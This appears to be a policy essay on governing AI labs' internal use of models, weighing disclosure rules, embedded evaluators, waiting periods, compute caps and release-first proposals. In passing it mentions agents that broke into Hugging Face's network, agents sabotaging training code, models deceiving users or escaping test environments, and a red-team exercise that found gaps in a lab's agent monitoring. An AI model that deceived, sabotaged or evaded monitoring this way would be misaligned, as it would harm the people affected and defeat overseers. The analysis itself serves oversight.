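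Financial rules for captives are mostly about whether an insurer can pay after something goes wrong. A lab with $131 billion could meet a high capital requirement and still run agents that attack strangers. Captive regulation does deal with prevention to some extent, since Vermont makes an applicant show that the businesses it will insure have adequate programmes for preventing losses. But prevention is a small part of captive regulation, and it would have to be the main part of any similar rules for AI.

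Trout adds that solvency rules set only a minimum. Because a captive does not sell to the wider market, it has little reason to protect its financial rating. If the parent wants to take more risk than outsiders think wise, the captive will probably agree and accept the downgrade.

### Could suppliers do the work of fronting insurers?

Captives are private, but they deal with fronting insurers and reinsurers, which can ask for their accounts, demand collateral and turn down their business. An AI system used only inside a lab has no buyer to make such demands, but it does have suppliers, because training and running it takes many chips, which the lab often rents.

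*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, and whether a customer's use matches what it has reported. They could probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. If officials suspected that someone had trained a powerful model without reporting it, they could ask the cloud company to confirm it.

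Information from cloud companies and chip suppliers would help most with a new or secretive lab that regulators might not otherwise know to ask about, and less with a known lab's internal systems. A cloud company might see that a customer was running a large model, but probably not whether the users were paying subscribers or the lab's own engineers. It would not normally see which permissions an agent had or what the agent was trying to do. A chip supplier knows even less, because it can count only the chips it delivered.

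Some labs also supply themselves with computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no independent cloud company is in a position to monitor its internal models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out this gap and suggests that large technology companies might monitor and keep records of their own internal use. Those records would be useful to an inspector, but the companies would still be assessing themselves.

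The suppliers' incentives are a bigger obstacle. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traced several of Anthropic's contracts through other companies' filings. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for cloud services under an agreement that runs to May 2029. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

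All of these businesses could lose a great deal of money if Anthropic didn't pay its bills, but SpaceX and Broadcom would not have to compensate a hospital if an Anthropic agent broke into its network. Whoever did have to compensate the hospital would be the counterpart of the fronting insurer. The lenders are more like the banks that wrote letters of credit for life insurers' captives and could rely on the parent company's guarantee. Broadcom's guarantee probably has the same effect, since it gives the lenders a reason to study Broadcom rather than Anthropic.

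A supplier earning $15 billion a year from one customer would also hesitate to report that customer to a regulator. Credit Suisse had its own money at risk with Archegos and still handed back collateral when the client asked. SpaceX may also be too willing to report Anthropic, because it owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic would not want a competitor inspecting how it uses its models, and a regulator could not be sure whether a complaint from that competitor was about safety.

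Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. Any lab would take the threat of losing that much computing power seriously, but cancellation is far too slow to interrupt a misbehaving agent. Suppliers look useful for checking whether a lab has declared its large models, but they are a poor substitute for someone who can see what the models do.

#### Insurers as the missing outsider

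Embedded evaluators have the opposite weakness, since they look at the right risk but lose nothing if they misjudge it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts assessors that developers hire with American car insurers, which fund crash-test ratings because they cover the cost of crashes. An insurer that covered a lab's liability would also have money at stake if the lab's systems caused harm. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts its premiums based on the results.

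Insurers do not want to cover companies that build AI models. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry lacked enough capacity for them, Insurance Journal reported. Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The filing also mentions insurers' limited expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

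Trout expects, from talking to insurers, that a few might cover a lab for up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the coverage limit, and that the market would fail well before coverage reached $2 billion. Labs could afford a $2 billion policy if insurers offered one. At 10%, it would cost $200 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

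Trout would therefore bar pure captives and push the labs to found an insurer together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) develops this idea of a mutual insurer, in which the labs would review one another's incidents. It resembles what Vermont calls an association captive or a risk retention group. Each lab would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their mistakes. But an insurer covers only what the law makes its customer pay for, so a mutual would have little reason to guard against harms that are diffuse or hard to trace, such as a flaw that passes from an internal model to its successor.

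### The case for light oversight

Someone could also use the history of captives to argue that labs should be left alone. Thousands of captives have operated for decades under light rules, and most have done their job. US captives rated by AM Best did better than comparable commercial insurers from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Rated Captives Keep Outpacing Commercial Market Despite Softer Recent Results* (2026). They spent $89.10 on claims and expenses for every $100 of premium, while the commercial insurers spent $96.70. AM Best estimated that captives had saved their owners $8.2 billion over the period. The worst episode in this history, the life insurers' reserve deals, arguably does not count, because a draft of the IAIS's *Application Paper on Regulation and Supervision of Captives Insurers* (2015) excluded insurance groups' internal reinsurance vehicles from its definition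 of a captive.

Much of this is right, but the figures cover only captives that sought a rating, which are probably among the better run, and a captive can improve its ratio by overcharging its parent. Still, there is no evidence in the record that ordinary captives are dangerous.

The record supports light rules where losses stay with the owner. The life insurers' vehicles went wrong when losses no longer stayed there, and this matters to the families who relied on them whether or not the vehicles are called captives. Even under light rules, the captives that did well in those figures had a licence and a supervisor, so their success cannot show that a lab would do well without either.

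Three other objections concern the cost of oversight.

Officials who hold a lab's valuable methods could leak them or lose them to hackers. Kwon and Casper accept that labs have legitimate trade secrets, but point out that other industries let regulators verify confidential information without publishing it. To do this for AI, governments would have to build up secure premises and expert staff. Regulators of captive insurers already work this way, although the life insurers' captives show that confidentiality can go too far when it shuts out other states' regulators.

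*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* raises the less familiar worry that an agency with deep access to every lab could misuse it. The agency could use safety reports to track the labs' capabilities, press them to work with the intelligence services, or punish a lab that had fallen out of political favour. Confidentiality would not prevent this and could make it easier. Narrow legal powers and courts would help, but a lab that distrusts its government still has reason to prefer an independent evaluator.

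Safety researchers use helpful-only models and deliberately flawed ones to find out what can go wrong, and a heavy approval process could slow them down. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line between research and use could discourage beneficial experiments. The size of this effect is hard to judge because no government has tried such a process on a lab. One of the few clues is OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company chose to run even though it takes considerable computing power. The objection is strongest against requiring approval for each experiment. It is weak against requiring a list of models, which would barely slow anyone down.

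Anthropic told investors that added safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the company as also saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its AI, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A rule that binds every large lab in a country removes most of the competitive disadvantage between them, which is an argument for law over voluntary restraint. Smaller firms could still suffer, since big companies can more easily afford fixed compliance costs, although the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws exempts many smaller firms.

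A national rule cannot do the same for competition between countries. China's rules on generative AI do not apply to internal use, so a demanding American law would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. The size of that disadvantage depends on what the law requires. A quarterly report takes a lab very little time, but a wait of several months before each new model could erase the lab's lead over its own customers, which in Anthropic's case was recently about two months.

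## What rules for internal use have been proposed, and how would they work?

Most of the detailed proposals date from the autumn of 2026. The mildest would make labs report on the models they use internally. The most demanding would bar labs from using a new model for AI R&D until the public had used it for 90 days.

The broadest plan is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November by Amodei, who heads a company it would regulate. It outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's investor newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

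### What should start the duty?

A law on internal use needs a trigger other than a sale. One option is for the duty to begin when a lab relies on a model for real work, such as writing training code or generating data for a product. The "privileged tasks" that Charnock and colleagues use to define internal models would serve as a list of such work. This trigger follows the risk closely, but someone, usually the lab, will have to decide when trying a model out becomes relying on it. California's undefined term "extensively" has the same weakness.

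The other option is a mechanical limit, such as a cap on the total computing power a lab has used to run the model. Suppose the limit is 100,000 chip-hours. A lab that runs its new model on 1,000 chips reaches it in 100 hours, or just over four days, while a team using 20 chips takes about seven months. The total comes from the lab's own records, so nobody has to make a judgment about whether the limit has been reached.

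Each kind of trigger misses cases that the other would catch. A function trigger might have missed the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but a test with tens of thousands of agents uses a lot of computing power and could well have passed a mechanical limit. A single agent with permission to change training code matters a great deal but uses very little computing power, so a mechanical limit could miss it. Legislators could use both triggers and have the duty start when either one is met.

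A lab could try to stay under a mechanical limit by dividing the work among several variants of a model. To prevent this, the limit would have to count all versions from one large pre-training run together, as the European Commission already does for other purposes. The limit would also need regular updates, because a chip-hour yields more capability each year.

Amodei's plan has a simpler trigger. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The start of a big training run is fairly easy to date, and it comes early enough to cover the research stage. But the plan applies only to new models, and a lab that keeps training the same model could argue for months that it doesn't have a new one.

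### A conditional exemption: medical devices made in hospitals

Lawmakers could also start by covering everything and then exempt internal use on conditions. EU law does this for medical devices. Hospitals sometimes make devices that nobody sells, such as a program that calculates radiation doses. Under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), a hospital that makes a device and uses it only in-house escapes most of the regulation, although the device must still meet the relevant general safety requirements. The hospital keeps the exemption only if it:

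- does not transfer the device to another legal entity
- makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system
- explains in its records why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs as well
- publishes a declaration that identifies the device and admits any safety requirement it does not fully meet
- documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for an inspector to check them
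- reviews what happens when staff use the device, and corrects problems.

National authorities can demand information, inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of device. The exemption does not cover industrial-scale manufacture. A parallel regulation for diagnostic tests has similar conditions.

The hospital doesn't need advance approval, so the burden is modest. But it must meet conditions to be exempt, and the full rules apply if it stops meeting them. By contrast, a model kept in-house is automatically exempt from the duties that the US state laws attach to release.

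Applied to AI, this design would let a lab use an unreleased model without meeting the requirements for a public one, as long as it published the model's name, kept proper records and let inspectors in. Publishing the name may be the most useful condition, because it would produce a list of internal models, which no US regulator has now, with almost no burden on the lab.

Under the condition about equivalent products, a lab would have to explain why a model already on sale could not do the job, and it could nearly always answer that the new one is better. To have any effect, the condition would have to require weighing that improvement against the extra risk. The limit on industrial production would be harder to adapt, because thousands of copies of an agent running day and night look more like a factory than a hospital workshop. A strict reading would deny the exemption to the AI R&D that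 labs most want to do.

Hospitals are also an easier case, because a dose calculator does the same job every day for patients the hospital knows, while an AI agent may do something unexpected to a stranger's computer. And the hospital writes its own justification, which the authority may never ask to see.

### What labs would report

Charnock and colleagues drew up a detailed list of what labs should disclose about their internal models, in four categories.

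| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software skills; the share of internal computing that goes to internal models | How fast the lab is moving, and how far ahead of its products |
| Usage | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | How far a mistake could spread before someone noticed |
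| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the lab has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether the safeguards have faced a serious test |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what the lab will do if the model behaves worryingly | Who is responsible, and what they have promised to do |

Charnock and colleagues wrote the list partly for the regular summaries that California and New York laws require, because the laws specify little about what the summaries should contain. They suggest updating the test scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, so that the scores would include a model introduced and retired between two quarterly summaries.

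Some of the proposed measures need careful interpretation. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 changes a week to its training process and experts review 90% of them, leaving 100 unreviewed. If agents raise the number of changes to 10,000 and the reviewed share falls to 80%, 2,000 go unreviewed. The reviewed share has fallen only slightly, but the number of unreviewed changes has risen twentyfold, so a regulator would want both figures. Test scores are also a problem because the best models already score near the maximum on some of the suggested tests.

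The main objection is that these disclosures would give away trade secrets. A rival could learn where in the training process a lab uses its models, or that a big new model is coming. Competitors who learned that a lab had shifted much of its computing power to internal use might also do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have labs publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They would also let labs briefly delay telling the public which family a model belongs to.

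That deals with most of the secrecy problem, but not with a lab's fear of embarrassment. A lab that lets agents work for days without supervision may not want even a regulator to know, which gives it a reason to describe its practices vaguely. Charnock and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't fully remove this worry.

A lab also can't report what it doesn't know. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Before that exercise, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that it had monitoring in place without mentioning these weaknesses.

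In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Because this kind of duty depends on how a company builds its models, it could cover a model used in that work whether or not the lab releases it.

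### Inspectors with a right to be there

Stix and colleagues, in their 2025 primer for Apollo Research, recommended several layers of protection around internal use. Labs would test their systems for scheming, decide who may use which system for what, and set up an internal body to oversee this. They would also share important information with selected outsiders, especially governments, and plan with them for emergencies. These measures would apply from the start of internal use, whether or not the system is released, but most of them rely on the lab to do the checking.

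Amodei's November plan would legally require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices were good enough and whether they worked as described. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, where he admitted that Anthropic's reports ran to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

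Anthropic can end its present arrangement, a weakness that a law would fix. A law would also let the evaluators compare labs. They could still miss a model that nobody showed them. One remedy is to give them the lab's computing records, since a large model is hard to run without leaving a trace in those records.

The most far-reaching part of Amodei's plan would let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

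Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any procedure for using this power can avoid contested judgement calls, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland still supports the power because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. That is a good reason to take the decision away from companies, but it would be just as hard for an official to make.

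Another part of the plan depends on the same kind of judgement. It would block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold and the company's safety and security have not kept up (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This would leave state reporting rules on internal use in place. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have obeyed the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both the federal minimum and liability.

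### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. The limit is meant to keep labs from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

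As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Staff can still use it for safety and security work, Parekh reports. The company may lengthen the wait later, but it is currently well short of what its chief executive recommends for everyone, as The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

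#### What the wait does to a lab's schedule

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 60 days and always uses the best model it is allowed to. Without a required wait before internal use, staff use Model 4 to build Model 5 from the first day. With a 14-day wait, they use Model 3 for the first 14 days, or 23% of the cycle, and then switch to Model 4. With a 90-day wait, they never use Model 4 to build Model 5, because Model 5 is finished before the wait ends.

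| Waiting period | Which models help build Model 5 | Average age of the helping model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model 4 for 60 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | Model 3 for 14 days, then Model 4 for 46 | 44 days |
| 60 days | Model 3 for 60 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | Model 2 for 30 days, then Model 3 for 30 | 120 days |

The wait makes the helping model older, on average, by the length of the wait. Models have recently gained 28.8 points a year on Anthropic's index, so a 14-day wait would set the helping model back about 1 point and a 90-day wait about 7.

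The table doesn't account for the lab falling behind schedule because it has to use an older model during the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that research runs at 70% of full speed with the older model. In a 14-day wait, the lab does 9.8 days' worth of work, so it falls 4.2 days behind. A 60-day wait sets it back 18 days, and Model 5 arrives after 78 days instead of 60. The delay is much shorter than the waiting period because the lab loses only the difference in research speed between the new model and the old one.

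#### How much time would it buy?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic can no longer control its AI after six more generations of Claude, the 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 84 days in total. Häggström considers this absurdly little when Anthropic could stop altogether, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

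The 84-day figure is on the high side because it is based on no progress being made during each wait. Two other estimates include work done with the older model during that time.

| Estimate | What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström | Loss of control, after six generations | 84 days at most | – |
| Lifland | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
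| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's figures come from the same group's modelling, so the rough agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lifland reports medians of very wide ranges and assumes that labs apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so the real delay could be shorter.

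Even so, the estimates give a fair idea of scale. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would gain far less time than that. Lifland still likes the idea and sees some value in Anthropic practising it. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would gain more time than the company's postponement of the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, that postponement gains only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

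A waiting period can also give people time to examine a new model. Two weeks is enough for a focused look but far too little for a full assessment. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack, but METR needed 78 days to assess the speed of Anthropic's research. Neither version of the wait requires anyone to approve the model at the end. Unless a regulator adds that requirement, the lab can use a model with serious unsolved problems to build its successor once the time runs out.

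#### Ways around a waiting period

Anthropic's wait begins "after training", and a company has some choice about when to call training finished. If staff would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway, the wait adds no delay. A lab could also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater", unless the rule compares each version with the last one that completed a wait.

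The exception for safety work is another loophole, because research on making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work but can also make the model more useful. Without the exception, though, a lab couldn't use its best model to look for the flaws that the waiting period is meant to reveal.

Checking whether a lab follows a rule about which model its staff may use requires a reliable account of what all the lab's computers are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring.

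### Limiting computing power instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such an account could work. The lab would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the person or agent that started it and, where relevant, the model that ran. It would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and "capabilities R&D" (work that makes models more capable). It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

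With that in place, a regulator could limit the share of computing power that goes to capabilities R&D. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed chips serve customers, so the lab still earns money from them. Larsen and Dean estimate elsewhere that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is much longer than the estimates for the waiting period, although it comes from the same group, which calls it rough.

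Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason for rules to target chips. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli points out that when a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share at less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, so the question is open.

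Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI agents. Cutting the share of compute from 66% to 15% and leaving labour unchanged would reduce the speed to about 51% of what it was. But agents run on chips too, so a cap would also reduce the labour. If both fell in the same proportion, the speed would drop to 23%.

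Labs could evade a cap by renting chips that don't appear in the log or by labelling capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, but nobody has tried this at a working lab. Some work also improves both capabilities and safety. They classify it as capabilities R&D, which closes one loophole but counts some useful safety research against the cap.

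A cap limits how much R&D a lab does, while a wait restricts which models it can use for that work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge the cap about as good as the wait or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. For internal-only systems, the wait has an advantage that their comparison of delays leaves out. It applies to the newest model, which people outside the lab know least about, while a lab under a cap could give that model the most sensitive work on the first day.

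#### The objection from China

Either rule would slow American labs while Chinese labs carried on. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait actually delayed US labs by 126 days and Chinese labs lost no time, the delay would use up about a third to two thirds of that lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI does more of the research, computing power provides more of the research labor. Parrack concludes that the US could slow down and catch up again. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It also supports a waiting period better than a cap, which would keep the US from using much of its computing advantage for R&D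 while the cap was in force.

Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that the US would need an agreement with China to make the risk very small, because doing so would take many years of slowdown and the US lead isn't that long. If so, a domestic waiting period would be only a first step.

### Release first, then use

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a condition to Amodei's wait: a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. The 90 days would start at release instead of at the end of training, so a lab that needed 45 days to prepare a model for release would wait 135 days in all. On the 60-day schedule above, the lab would build Model 5 with Model 1 for the first 15 days and Model 2 for the remaining 45.

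Brinton's version, published a week earlier, would let labs use only publicly released models for internal R&D, with no waiting period after release. Brinton says this would not slow frontier development enough by itself, but would let outsiders watch what was happening without costing the labs much revenue. Anthropic's internal models have recently been about two months ahead of its public ones, so the rule would at first have an effect similar to a 60-day wait. The company could reduce the effect by releasing its models sooner.

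Both versions make internal use depend on a release, so the existing rules about releases would cover the models that matter most. Millions of users would also find faults that a small team of evaluators might miss. Patel hopes that this would give labs practice in fixing misaligned models and stop the leading company from gaining too much power in private. It would also counter a trend Patel expects, in which labs release less as progress speeds up because safeguards, legal work and product design take effort that could go into the next model.

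In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal R&D only if Fable, its public counterpart, was also available. Patel does not want labs to release everything. Labs could take as long as they needed to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research so that rivals gained less from it.

That concession makes the rule easier to comply with but also easier to evade. If the public version has different safeguards and refuses certain work, someone has to decide whether it counts as the same model. A lab could release a weakened version, or charge so much that hardly anyone used it. The law would need to set a minimum number of users and limit how far the two versions could differ. Public use would also reveal little about how the model behaves with access to a lab's training code, because no customer has that access.

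#### When a model seems too dangerous to release

One objection is that some models shouldn't be released, a fear that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already have about their strongest internal models. Patel replies that a lab that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it with building the next one. AdamYedidia (2026) restates this argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, saying that a lab should take the smaller risk of releasing a model before the bigger risk of using it to build its successor.

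The answer works well when the danger is that the model itself will misbehave. A model that deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment will probably do so wherever it runs, and inside the lab it may have access to training data, security systems and thousands of copies of itself. So it makes little sense to keep such a model from the public but let it train its successor.

The risk of public misuse need not rule out internal use. Suppose a model never does anything its users don't want, but can help a skilled person make a biological weapon. Far fewer people could misuse it inside the lab, so the lab could reasonably use it for AI R&D without releasing it. The lab would still have to protect the weights from theft and watch for malicious insiders, but it could do both without making the model safe for public use.

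Patel replies that the two problems overlap, because if a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone with a weapon, they can't be relied on to catch agents sabotaging the next model. This is partly right, since both tasks depend on working out what a model is doing. But the monitors have to detect different things. An excellent filter for dangerous biology can still miss a tampered training file, and a lab that is good at detecting sabotage could be poor at stopping people who keep finding new ways to trick its model.

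Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, Parekh reports. Patel's rule and Brinton's would each also bar the company from using those models for AI R&D, which its own 14-day policy allows. If misuse is the only problem, these release-first rules would stop work that may be fairly safe. They would also tempt the company to release the models before the filters were ready, because every extra week of preparation would delay its research.

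A rule could treat misbehavior and misuse separately. If a lab held a model back because the model misbehaved, the lab could not use that model to build a successor. If the only concern was misuse, the lab could let vetted outside researchers work with the model for 90 days instead of releasing it to everyone. This would lose most of the public scrutiny that Patel wants, but people outside the lab would still examine the model. Labs would also have a strong reason to say that misuse was the only concern, so someone with access to their internal test results would have to check that claim.
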